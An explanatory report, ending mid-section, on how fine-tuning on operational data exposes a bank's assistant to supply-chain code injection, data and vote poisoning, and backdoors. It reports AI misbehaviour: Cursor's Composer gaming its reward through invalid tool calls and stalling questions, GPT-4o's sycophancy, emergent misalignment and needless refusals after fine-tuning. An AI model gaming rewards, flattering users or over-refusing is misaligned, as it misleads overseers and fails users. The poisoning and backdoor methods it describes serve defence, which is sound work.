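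The defence is still reasonable for the diagram's main purpose, which is to show non-specialists where an attack on training, inputs or outputs could enter. The bank's engineers could use the diagram after adding a testing step, the owner of each part and the shared hardware. It would not work for the ten banks with a joint fraud detector, because their system has no single training dataset like the one at the centre of the upper box.

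## What enters the training environment and how fine-tuning changes a model

On 1 April the bank starts its monthly fine-tuning run. It trains the model now in service on 2,000 rated chats from March, using a training program that depends on several open-source libraries. The run produces a new checkpoint, which the bank tests before release. Anyone who can change the starting model, the chats, the training program or its libraries can change the checkpoint.

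### How the training program changes the weights

For each chat, the program gives the model the customer's message and compares the model's predictions with the reply in the dataset, one token at a time. It measures the error with a quantity called the loss:

*L*(*w*) = −Σₜ log *P*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁; *w*)

Here *w* stands for the weights, *x* for the customer's message and *y*ₜ for the *t*-th token of the reply. *P* is the probability the model assigns to that token given the message and the earlier tokens of the reply. The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, so it is small when the model assigns the reply a high probability. A token with a probability of 90% adds about 0.1, and one with 1% adds about 4.6.

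The program then works out, for every weight, whether raising or lowering it would reduce the loss, and moves the weight slightly in that direction. A setting called the learning rate controls the size of the move. If the program handles 32 chats per step, it gets through all 2,000 in 63 steps.

The formula does not depend on whether a reply is true. If a March chat includes the statement that refunds take a day when they actually take a week, training makes that statement more probable. The bank can use the ratings to remove bad replies, but the model learns to imitate whatever stays in the dataset.

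### Low-rank adaptation

Training every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory because the program keeps extra numbers for each weight it trains. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, a method that needs less memory.

Much of a language model consists of matrices, which are tables of weights. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 of them. LoRA leaves this matrix, *W*₀, as it is and trains two narrow ones. *B* has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and *A* has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. The model then uses

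*W* = *W*₀ + *BA*

*B* and *A* have 32,768 weights each, so the program trains 65,536 weights, or 0.39% of the 16,777,216 in *W*₀. Their product is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the same size as *W*₀, so the program can add the two. The number 8 is the rank of the update, or how many independent patterns of change it can contain. *B* starts as all zeros, so training begins from the unaltered model.

Training 0.39% of the weights can still change a model's behaviour substantially, because the product *BA* can alter all 16.8 million entries of the matrix. In most of Hu and colleagues' tests, LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning or better.

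The trained matrices make up a small file called an adapter. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, and using a rank of 4 and updating only some of its matrices cut the saved file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. An operator can keep many adapters beside one base model and switch between them, or merge one into the base so that the model runs as fast as before. Merging leaves a single matrix that doesn't show which part came from the adapter.

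### Model files that run code

The bank downloaded its original model from the vendor. Some model file formats can store executable instructions as well as weights. Python's pickle format, for example, saves objects as a series of instructions for rebuilding them, which can include function calls. Python carries out these instructions as it loads the file, so an attacker could add one that sends the bank's passwords to an outside server as soon as the bank loads the model.

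Kiribuchi and colleagues call this attack code injection. It also works with TensorFlow's SavedModel format and with Keras files that contain Lambda layers, which hold small pieces of custom code. These formats support code by design, so a software update cannot simply remove the danger.

A safetensors file has no place for instructions. It starts with a list of each matrix's name, number type, size and position, and the rest is the numbers. The loading program copies the numbers into memory and runs nothing from the file. Kiribuchi and colleagues also recommend GGUF and ONNX, two other formats without embedded code. A safetensors file can still hold a backdoored model, and it offers no protection if the bank's engineers also run a Python script that the publisher supplied with the model.

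Attackers have used unsafe files in practice. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes the discovery in early 2024 of more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. The attackers had put their code in pickle files. The site had new protections by early 2025, but similar malicious models were still appearing. Keras added a safe mode for Lambda layers but still used the old, vulnerable code to load files from older versions, so an attacker could bypass the protection in an up-to-date library by using a file in the old format.

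Smith and Ingram recommend checking a file's cryptographic checksum or signature and testing new models in an isolated environment. A matching checksum confirms that the bank has the file the publisher posted, but it doesn't help if the publisher is the attacker. The bank therefore also needs to test any model from an unknown source in isolation.

### Poisoned training code and adapters

Kiribuchi and colleagues describe a form of model poisoning in which the attacker changes the training algorithm or its settings so that the model memorises far more of its data than it should. The deployed model may then repeat that data to outsiders. At the bank, setting the training program to go through the March chats fifty times instead of once might have this effect. Checking the data would not reveal the attack, because every chat would be genuine.

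The training program also relies on other people's code. In late 2022, an attacker uploaded a package called "torchtriton" to the public Python index, using the same name as a component of the nightly test version of PyTorch, a widely used training library. Python's installer gave priority to the public index, so it fetched the attacker's package, which collected usernames, system settings and files and sent them out. The package did not alter models, but malicious code inside a training environment could also change the weights.

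Attackers can also target a model through adapters. The second edition of the Japan AI Safety Institute's guide lists distributing malicious adapters as a way to make a language model malfunction. A bank that trusts its vendor's model might still download an adapter from a stranger, perhaps to improve answers in Portuguese, and the stranger could use it to change how the model behaves.

Kiribuchi and colleagues recommend code audits, integrity checks and traceable versions of models and programs. The bank also needs to test the exact version it will release, because operators often convert weights to less precise numbers to save memory. Smith and Ingram cite research in which attackers prepared a model so that this conversion triggered the bad behaviour, which a test of the original weights would miss.

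### The 250-document experiment

Datasets are too large for people to read in full, so it matters how much poisoned data an attacker needs. Earlier experiments expressed this amount as a share of the dataset, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens of planted text, which few attackers could place.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether the share or the number of poisoned documents matters. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and trained some of the smaller ones on half or double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random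 and ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. It counted as a success if perplexity, a measure of how hard text is to predict, rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

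The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. If success had depended on the share of training tokens, the largest model would have needed more than 5,000 documents. Larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the greater amount of clean text.

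The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack reached an 80% success rate with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In datasets of 1,000, lowering the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. If the bank's model behaved the same way, 90 planted chats among its 2,000 could be enough.

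Searching the dataset for harmful text may not find planted examples. In *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), the planted replies consisted only of a word of agreement such as "Sure". After fine-tuning, a trigger could still lead the model to go on to produce harmful content.

The figure of 250 has important limits. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn, and 13 billion parameters is small for a commercial model. The researchers put the documents straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters. They also did not show that the gibberish backdoor survives the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate test, they taught models to answer in German after a trigger and then fine-tuned them to answer in English even when the question was in German. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate to below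 30%. This test favoured the defender because the new examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a bank that does not know what an attacker planted cannot write such examples.

### What later work found

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a comment posted on a web page would end up in training data. In a sample from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, 3.4% of pages had comment sections. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5% of those then passed the usual filters. Multiplying these rates gives about a 0.13% chance of success per page. An attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the data, which automated posting makes feasible.

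However, the planted comments averaged 38 words, while the poisoned documents in the 2025 experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so it is far from clear that 250 comments would have the same effect as 250 documents. Some developers use a model to rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues also found that this rewriting removes gibberish but keeps about two-thirds of planted false claims.

A more dangerous backdoor can survive later training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset, then trained the models on clean data to act as agents that run commands on a computer. The poisoned documents stated a rule in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a software change. When a request mentioned a file path containing the word "anthropic", the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, often wrote a command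 to download and run the attacker's program. It did so at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test requests, compared with 51.9% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1% for a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

This attack used about half a million documents. In a single training run with only 2,500 documents and a rare string of characters as the trigger, the agent wrote the command for 1.4% of requests. The gibberish experiment had a much stronger result with 250 documents, so 250 cannot be a general threshold, and the number needed depends on what the attacker wants the model to do.

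The evidence on model size also conflicts. The agents' backdoor was stronger in larger models, but when Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over another, larger models kept less of it after clean fine-tuning. The planted behaviours were very different, and no model in either experiment had more than 4 billion parameters, so little can be inferred from either result about the largest commercial models.

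An attacker may only want to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that the loss of overall quality does depend on the poisoned share of the data. A large clean dataset is therefore a better defence against general damage than against a backdoor.

### Damage without an attacker

Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when every training example is harmless. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi and colleagues found that training on ordinary instruction data could weaken a model's refusal of dangerous requests.

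Souly and colleagues came across other side effects when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, on 1,000 examples. They tested each version on 100 questions per benchmark:

| Measure | Original model | Fine-tuned without poison | Fine-tuned with 100 poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, easy science questions | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| Correct, harder science questions | 84% | 41% | 54% |
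| Correct, everyday physical reasoning | 76% | 58% | 69% |
| Refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous | 6% | 29% | 39% |

Correct answers dropped partly because the fine-tuning data contained no multiple-choice questions, so the model often wrote an explanation when the test required a letter. Even so, refusing harmless questions makes the assistant worse for customers. The poisoned model lost less accuracy than the clean one, possibly because its training data was more varied, so a bank cannot use a fall in scores to detect poisoning.

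In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned on computer code with security holes gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on the same kind of insecure code presented as teaching material. The purpose implied by the examples therefore seems to matter as well as their content.

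Later experiments have produced the effect with other subjects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports on three models narrowly fine-tuned on medicine, finance or sports. Each model answered 168 questions outside those subjects eight times. Between 27% and 35% of the answers were misaligned, with the highest rate in the finance model.

Other results suggest that the effect is less regular than these figures imply. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Schreiber and Goldstein tried to reproduce it in 12 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). Only two became misaligned consistently across repeated runs, and the effect was concentrated in the largest models. The paper also cites work on three countermeasures that reduced misaligned answers, though some still appeared when prompts contained particular triggers.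 An operator who tested only ordinary questions could wrongly conclude that the problem was gone.

Part of the disagreement comes from how misalignment is measured. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) points out that most studies use a small set of questions from the original experiment, and that the results change with the questions, the judge and the cut-off for a bad answer. Such tests can also count a loss of ability as misalignment. The paper measures eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, in eight models and with 13 fine-tuning datasets. Models with similar overall rates often behaved badly in very different ways, so although the effect is real, a single percentage is a poor guide to what a particular model will do.

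### Repeating the run every month

The bank's runs build on one another, so small changes can add up. If needless refusals rose by one percentage point a month, a test of 100 questions would have one more needless refusal after a month and 12 more after a year. Comparing each new model with the previous month's would probably miss the trend, so the bank also has to compare it with the version it launched.

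Ordinary support chats are unlike the datasets that researchers have used to cause emergent misalignment, and the results with secure code are reassuring. A month of confident but bad loan advice, rated highly by customers who liked the answers, would resemble those datasets more closely. The bank has more reason to look for this pattern than for occasional mistakes.

The bank should also be cautious about assuming that corrective fine-tuning has worked. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) put models through repeated cycles of harmful and corrective fine-tuning. The corrective training seemed to work quickly, but most of the rapid improvement disappeared once they controlled for reply length. If April's model looks better than March's, the bank should check whether it has stopped giving bad advice or only writes shorter answers.

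Every training run also gives supply-chain attackers another chance. If the training program fetches the latest libraries each month, the bank risks installing a malicious update twelve times a year. Pinning library versions and reviewing each change reduces this risk but delays security updates.

LoRA gives the bank a choice about how to build each new model. If it merges every adapter before training the next, then by the end of May its weights are

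*W* = *W*₀ + *B*₁*A*₁ + *B*₂*A*₂

where the first adapter comes from March's chats and the second from April's. Suppose the bank then discovers that some of March's chats were poisoned. Subtracting *B*₁*A*₁ is easy, but the program trained the second adapter on top of the first, so what remains is a combination that nobody has tested. The bank could instead train one new adapter each month, always from *W*₀, on all the chats it has kept. Each run would take longer, but the bank could delete the bad chats and train again without carrying over any weights that they had influenced.

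## How operational data becomes training data

The bank retrains its model every month because customers' questions change. A new card or a new kind of fraud brings requests that the original training data did not cover. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar change in how people used ChatGPT. They had started to ask for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen much less of a year earlier. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that developers usually leave a model fixed once they deploy it, so it does not learn from the new tasks it meets every day.

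Live use also shows how people behave, which is hard to simulate. Cursor, which makes a programming editor, trains its coding model Composer mainly in simulated environments. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) explains that the computer running the model's commands is much easier to simulate than the person directing the work. GitHub trained its coding assistant, Copilot, on data from Microsoft employees' use and reports that programmers then accepted more of its suggestions, but gives no figures.

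Developers are also short of new text. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford University, tells Kantrowitz (2026) in *Hey, You Should Probably Check Your Chatbot's Privacy Settings* that chats are "very valuable" because repeated training on AI-generated content leads to model collapse, a progressive loss of quality. That argument applies only to the questions the bank's customers write, since the model wrote the replies.

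### Logging and permission

The pipeline starts with the log. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) represents each entry as three pieces of text:

*d* = (*x*, *y*, *u*)

Here *x* is the user's request with any earlier conversation it depends on, *y* is the model's reply, and *u* is the user's next message. In the 3 March chat, *x* is the question about the $30 fee, *y* is the assistant's explanation, and *u* might be "thanks" or "that isn't what I asked".

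Commercial logs can hold much more than what the user types. GitHub's can include the code around the programmer's cursor, file names and how the programmer moves through a project, so a file name that a stranger chose can enter the training data. Anthropic sets a narrower limit and, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*, excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive unless the user copies it into the chat.

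The operator then needs permission to train on the log, and the large consumer services mostly obtain it by default. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reviews 28 policy documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats unless the user objected, and some offered no clear way to object. The finding is least certain for Amazon, because its privacy policy does not mention AI training and the evidence came from a notice in its Nova chatbot.

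The defaults were much the same in September 2026, according to Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*. The table below combines that survey with Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, and the policies of GitHub, Microsoft and Meta.

| Service | Default for personal accounts | What the user can do |
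|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Trains on chats | Opt out, but rating a reply may still add the whole conversation |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Trains on chats unless the user declines | Opt out, but chats flagged for a safety review may still train safety models |
| Gemini (Google) | Trains on chats while "Keep activity" is on | Turn it off, but sending feedback can add the last 24 hours of chats |
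| Copilot (Microsoft) | Trains on text chats but not voice | Opt out for future chats |
| Meta AI (Meta) | Adds people's interactions to its datasets continually | Object, in the UK and EU; US users have no opt-out |
| Grok (Engadget) | Trains on chats and public posts on X | Opt out |
| GitHub Copilot (GitHub) | Has trained on use of the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans since 24 April 2026 | Opt out |

Anthropic presents its training setting as a choice users make when they sign up. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, calls it an opt-out because training goes ahead unless the user turns it off.

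OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub exclude business customers' data from general training by default. If the bank rents its model from one of them on business terms, its customers' chats should stay out of that training. The bank still has to decide what permission it needs for its own monthly training runs.

An opt-out also applies only to future training. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, a user's data stays in models the company has already trained and in training that has already started.

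### Removing personal details and choosing chats

Before training, operators try to remove details that identify people. Microsoft removes details such as names, phone numbers and addresses, according to King and colleagues. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* describes separating chats from user IDs and filtering or obscuring sensitive data. These steps cannot catch everything. If a user writes that she is "the only baker in the village" and cannot pay her staff, the message identifies her even without her name.

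Cutting the link to the account also weakens security. If the bank later discovers that one customer planted false statements in dozens of chats, it cannot find all of those chats if it has deleted every link between chats and customers. It could instead replace each name with a random code and store the key that matches codes to customers in a separate, well-guarded place.

The next step is selection. For one of its Copilot features, GitHub's engineers used language models to grade samples and discarded the ambiguous ones. *WildReward* (2026) shows how much guesswork selection can involve. Its pipeline sorts users' follow-up messages into five levels of satisfaction. It counts some neutral-looking messages as positive if they closely resemble a message with positive feedback within two turns. This rule added about 12,310 positive examples, a 29% increase.

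*WildReward* also found that users often react badly when a model correctly refuses a request. At the bank, a customer might give a thumbs-down because the assistant would not reveal his wife's balance. If the bank treats every thumbs-down as a mistake by the assistant, it will train the model away from correct refusals like this one.

The purpose of a chat matters too. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) compares two public collections, one from a site where people test models and one from a free service people used for daily tasks. Chats from the testing site are shorter and contain more odd or ill-defined requests, so a model trained on them would learn from people who don't behave like ordinary customers.

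### Three kinds of signal

Once a chat is selected, the training program needs a signal for what to change. The simplest is a corrected answer. Google's human reviewers, for example, judge whether replies are poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones. If the bank's staff rewrite a bad reply about fees, the program can use the new version as the target and reduce the usual token-by-token fine-tuning loss. This method gives the bank the most control, but somebody has to write every answer.

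Comparing two answers takes less work than writing one. Developers commonly turn such preferences into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

*P*(*a* beats *b*) = σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*))

Here *r* is the score that a second network, the reward model, gives to an answer. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A 1-point lead raises an answer's chance to 73%, and a 2-point lead raises it to 88%. The chance depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't affect it.

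To train the reward model, the program reduces −log σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)) for each pair of answers in which people preferred *a* to *b*. This loss is about 0.13 if *a* scores 2 points higher than *b* and about 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, in which the main model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the program adjusts the main model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable.

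Like the loss in ordinary fine-tuning, the score does not measure truth. If 73% of customers prefer a reply with a false promise to an honest one, a well-fitted reward model will score the reply with the false promise 1 point higher.

A live service usually shows only one answer, so its log contains few natural pairs of answers to compare. An operator can sometimes show two answers and ask which is better, or pair a rejected answer with the correction staff wrote. A thumbs-up on a single answer is weaker evidence because it does not show what the customer would have thought of a different one.

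The third kind of signal is a reward computed from what the user does next. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a model that predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

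0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15. Training therefore pushes the model to show suggestions only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. A new model trained with a more complex version of this reward made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same amount of use, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the main benefit was fewer interruptions.

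Actions can be as ambiguous as ratings. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation that counts a suggestion as rejected if the user does not press Tab within 10 seconds. This rule would label good code as rejected if the programmer stopped to answer the phone.

A user's follow-up message can also serve as a training signal, without any score. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that compares the model's original reply with how the model would behave if it had already seen the user's next message, then trains the model towards the improved behaviour. Training on real conversations this way improved results on standard tests of alignment and instruction-following without harming other abilities. At the bank, such a method would let every customer who sends a second message influence the weights, not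 only the 2% who leave a rating.

The difficulty is deciding how widely to apply each message. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* notes that the same message may call for different changes in different situations, or for no lasting change. A bank customer who writes "just give me the number" wants a short answer about his balance, but the bank would not want equally short answers about the risks of a loan.

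### Testing, and how often to release

After training, the operator tests the new checkpoint. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month and tests each one offline, with its own staff, and in A/B tests, in which different groups of users get different versions. OpenAI described similar steps in 2025, with separate safety tests and hands-on trials by experts.

Operators repeat the whole cycle at different speeds. Some retrain occasionally, as OpenAI did when it made five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly the first year after its May 2024 launch. Others, like the bank, retrain on a fixed schedule. Cursor retrains its Tab model almost continuously. It needed only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new checkpoint and collect the data for the next step, compared with a month for the bank.

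Cursor works quickly because its training method needs fresh data. The method estimates how a small change in the weights would affect the average reward, and the estimate is unbiased only if the current model produced the suggestions. After an update, the existing log comes from the old model, so Cursor has to put the new one in front of users before it can calculate the next step. Nobody can read through the data in two hours, so the checks have to be largely automatic.

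### Cursor's five-hour cycle

In March 2026, Cursor described applying the same approach to Composer, which edits code and runs commands for a programmer. Each cycle begins with billions of tokens from live use of the current checkpoint. Cursor's software turns users' responses into rewards, updates all the weights and tests the resulting model. If the tests show no serious decline, Cursor releases the new checkpoint. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. Unlike the real-time learning that ANSSI advises against where possible, this process includes a test before each release.

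Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The model's edits stay in the user's code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Delay before a response | −10.3% |

These gains are modest, and Cursor published the changes without the underlying rates. The first measure is still a good one, because it tracks whether an edit stays in the code rather than whether the user approved it at first. Live learning supplements simulation but has not replaced it. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor trained a later model, Composer 2.5, with reinforcement learning in a simulated setting.

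Composer also learned to game its reward, which researchers call reward hacking. To read a file or run a command, the model has to write a tool call in the correct form. Cursor's software originally discarded any example with an invalid call. The model learned to write an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not receive a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

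In the other hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question. This was harder to spot because asking is often desirable, as when a request is unclear. Part of the reward depended on the edits made, and the model could not be penalised for code it did not write. Nothing in the reward pushed the model back towards editing, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

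In both cases the model had found a way to score zero when it expected to score less. Tab's designers offered that option on purpose by giving silence a reward of 0. The bank would create the same loophole if it scored only the chats customers rated. A model could avoid bad ratings by giving vague answers that nobody bothers to rate.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training increases the risk of reward hacking but argue that it also makes cheating harder to hide, since users with work to finish will complain. This is plausible for code, where a broken command or a missing edit is easy to see. But the argument depends on users disliking the faulty behaviour, and OpenAI had already released an update with a fault that many users liked.

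### OpenAI's withdrawn update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version was markedly sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI completed the release on 25 April. By Sunday 27 April, it had noticed a problem and changed the model's standing instructions as a quick remedy. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The new instructions were quick to apply because they changed only the context, but the cause of the problem was in the weights.

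OpenAI said it had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish a test of the ratings alone, so they are a likely contributor but not a proven sole cause.

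OpenAI's tests failed to catch the model's sycophancy before release. The offline results looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the model based on the users' response. Both the training and the A/B test drew on what users liked, so the A/B test was poorly suited to catching a model that pleased them too much. OpenAI has since committed to treating behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the A/B results look good.

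Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI, went further in a comment reproduced in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, calling it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. OpenAI still considers ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The bank could use thumbs-down ratings to find replies for its staff to examine, without directly rewarding the model for each thumbs-up.

### Feedback loops without an attacker

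Sycophancy can grow from one training run to the next because each model helps to produce the data for its successor. Suppose 20% of the bank's replies about loans are confident and the rest are cautious. Customers are one and a half times as likely to give a confident reply a thumbs-up, and the bank trains only on replies with a thumbs-up. If each new model reproduces the mix in its dataset, then

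odds next month = 1.5 × odds this month

where the odds are the number of confident replies for each cautious one. They start at 0.25. After six months they reach about 2.8, which means that 74% of replies are confident. After a year the figure is 97%, although no customer has tried to manipulate the model and their tastes have not changed.

Real fine-tuning reproduces its dataset less exactly, so the change would probably be slower. The bank can also limit the change by adding data from outside the loop. If staff wrote half the examples in every dataset and kept confident replies at the original 20% of those examples, the share in the model's replies would settle at about 29%.

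Customers also change in response to the model. People who like confident advice may ask for more of it, while those who lost money may leave and stop rating chats. In its first statement on the GPT-4o update, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A customer may give loan advice a thumbs-up within minutes, then miss a repayment a year later.

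A loop can also prevent the system from collecting evidence of its own mistakes. If Cursor's Tab model wrongly stopped making suggestions in a rare programming language, the log would contain no accepted suggestions in that language to correct the mistake. Reinforcement learning partly avoids this by allowing some randomness in the model's actions. Similarly, the bank's staff could check a random sample of all 100,000 monthly chats, rated or not, to track the share of confident replies. The sample would not show why that share was rising, because a group of customers deliberately rating confident replies highly would also raise it.

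## Poisoning and data leaks through fine-tuning on operational data

A customer can exploit the bank's monthly fine-tuning to change the assistant's answers for everyone, which is an attack on integrity. Customers may also be able to recover what someone else typed, which is a breach of confidentiality.

### Early attacks through feedback

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned partly from the people who talked to it. Users soon got it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Some of the worst posts were sentences that users had told Tay to repeat. Microsoft published little about how Tay learned, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the abuse came from a change in the model.

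Programming assistants later gave attackers a more precise route because they collect feedback, recording which suggestions programmers accept and how they correct the others. *FDI* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2024) showed how to attack an assistant through this feedback. Someone who poisons public code has to publish it and hope that a developer collects it. With feedback, an attacker can pick a particular assistant, open accounts that share their data and submit planted examples by script. After the next update, the attacker can use a few test questions to check whether the attack worked, then adjust it and try again.

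Operators filter the feedback they collect. Some discard code with syntax errors, and one system ignores corrections that differ greatly from the original suggestion. In the attack Sun and colleagues describe, the attacker discovers these rules by submitting several groups of examples, each following different rules, and observing which groups have an effect.

Sun and colleagues demonstrated two attacks, one through a model's context and one through its weights. For the first, they rebuilt Jigsaw, an assistant that places other users' corrected code in the context as examples, and planted feedback that made it suggest dangerous commands and malicious web addresses. For the second, they extended FauxPilot, an open-source code completion system, so that it kept training on feedback. A small number of planted examples created backdoors in its model, which then suggested insecure code, advertisements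 and malicious libraries. The existing defences they examined were ineffective.

These attackers could edit the code that went into the dataset. The bank's customers can only rate the assistant's replies, which seems to give them much less power.

### Changing a model with votes

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that votes can be enough to poison a model. Their attacker asks the model to toss a coin and give a true statement for heads and a false one for tails. The attacker then gives the response a thumbs-up if the statement is false and a thumbs-down if it is true. The attacker can also end the prompt with the question whose answer they want to change, such as "What is a wag?" (a wag is an animal the researchers made up).

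The coin makes the model give the false reply only some of the time. If the model never gave it, nobody could vote for it, and if the model always gave it, training would have little left to reinforce. In the researchers' tests, GPT-5 gave the false statement 43% of the time, Qwen 2.5-7B 47% and Zephyr-7B 68%.

For the main experiments, they trained Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 rated replies. Of these, 1,800 came from a public collection of ordinary ratings and 200 were planted. The training method, KTO, works with single votes and doesn't need pairs of answers. Its loss for each reply is

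loss = 1 − σ(*fβ*(*r* − *z*)), where *r* = log(*P*new / *P*old)

Here *f* is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. *P*old and *P*new are the probabilities of the reply before training and now, so *r* measures how much more likely the reply has become. The baseline *z* reflects how much the model as a whole has changed, *β* sets the strength of the effect, and σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. Training lowers the loss by making upvoted replies more probable and downvoted ones less so, regardless of who voted.

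After training, the researchers asked the model to choose between a true and a false statement. The share of false choices about the wag rose from 5% to 51%, or to 65% when the planted prompts had included the question. For false financial news, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500, the share rose from 34% to 80.7%. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so an ordinary quality check would not have revealed the attack.

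Guessing between two options gives 50%, so the 51% result means the model went from nearly always rejecting the wag to choosing at random. That is a large change, but the model still didn't give the false answer reliably. The attack was weaker still when the model had to answer in its own words. With datasets of up to 5,000 replies, the model kept giving its original answers about wags and financial news, even when 40% of the replies were planted. False answers appeared only when 5,000 of 10,000 replies were planted, and then in 16% of cases.

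Insecure code was much easier to plant. With 200 planted votes, the model left out a check of a website's identity in 60% of the programs it wrote. Hillel and colleagues conclude that shifting a model towards something it already does is easier than teaching it a new fact. The effect was much smaller when they used DPO, a method that trains on pairs of answers, at 11% on two-option questions and 5% in free answers. The experiments covered few subjects and only open models, and commercial services may have safeguards that outsiders cannot examine.

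The code result is the most relevant to the bank because the bank's assistant already tells some customers that the bank will refund a fee. An attacker who wants more such promises would be reinforcing a kind of reply the assistant already gives.

### The attacker's share of the data

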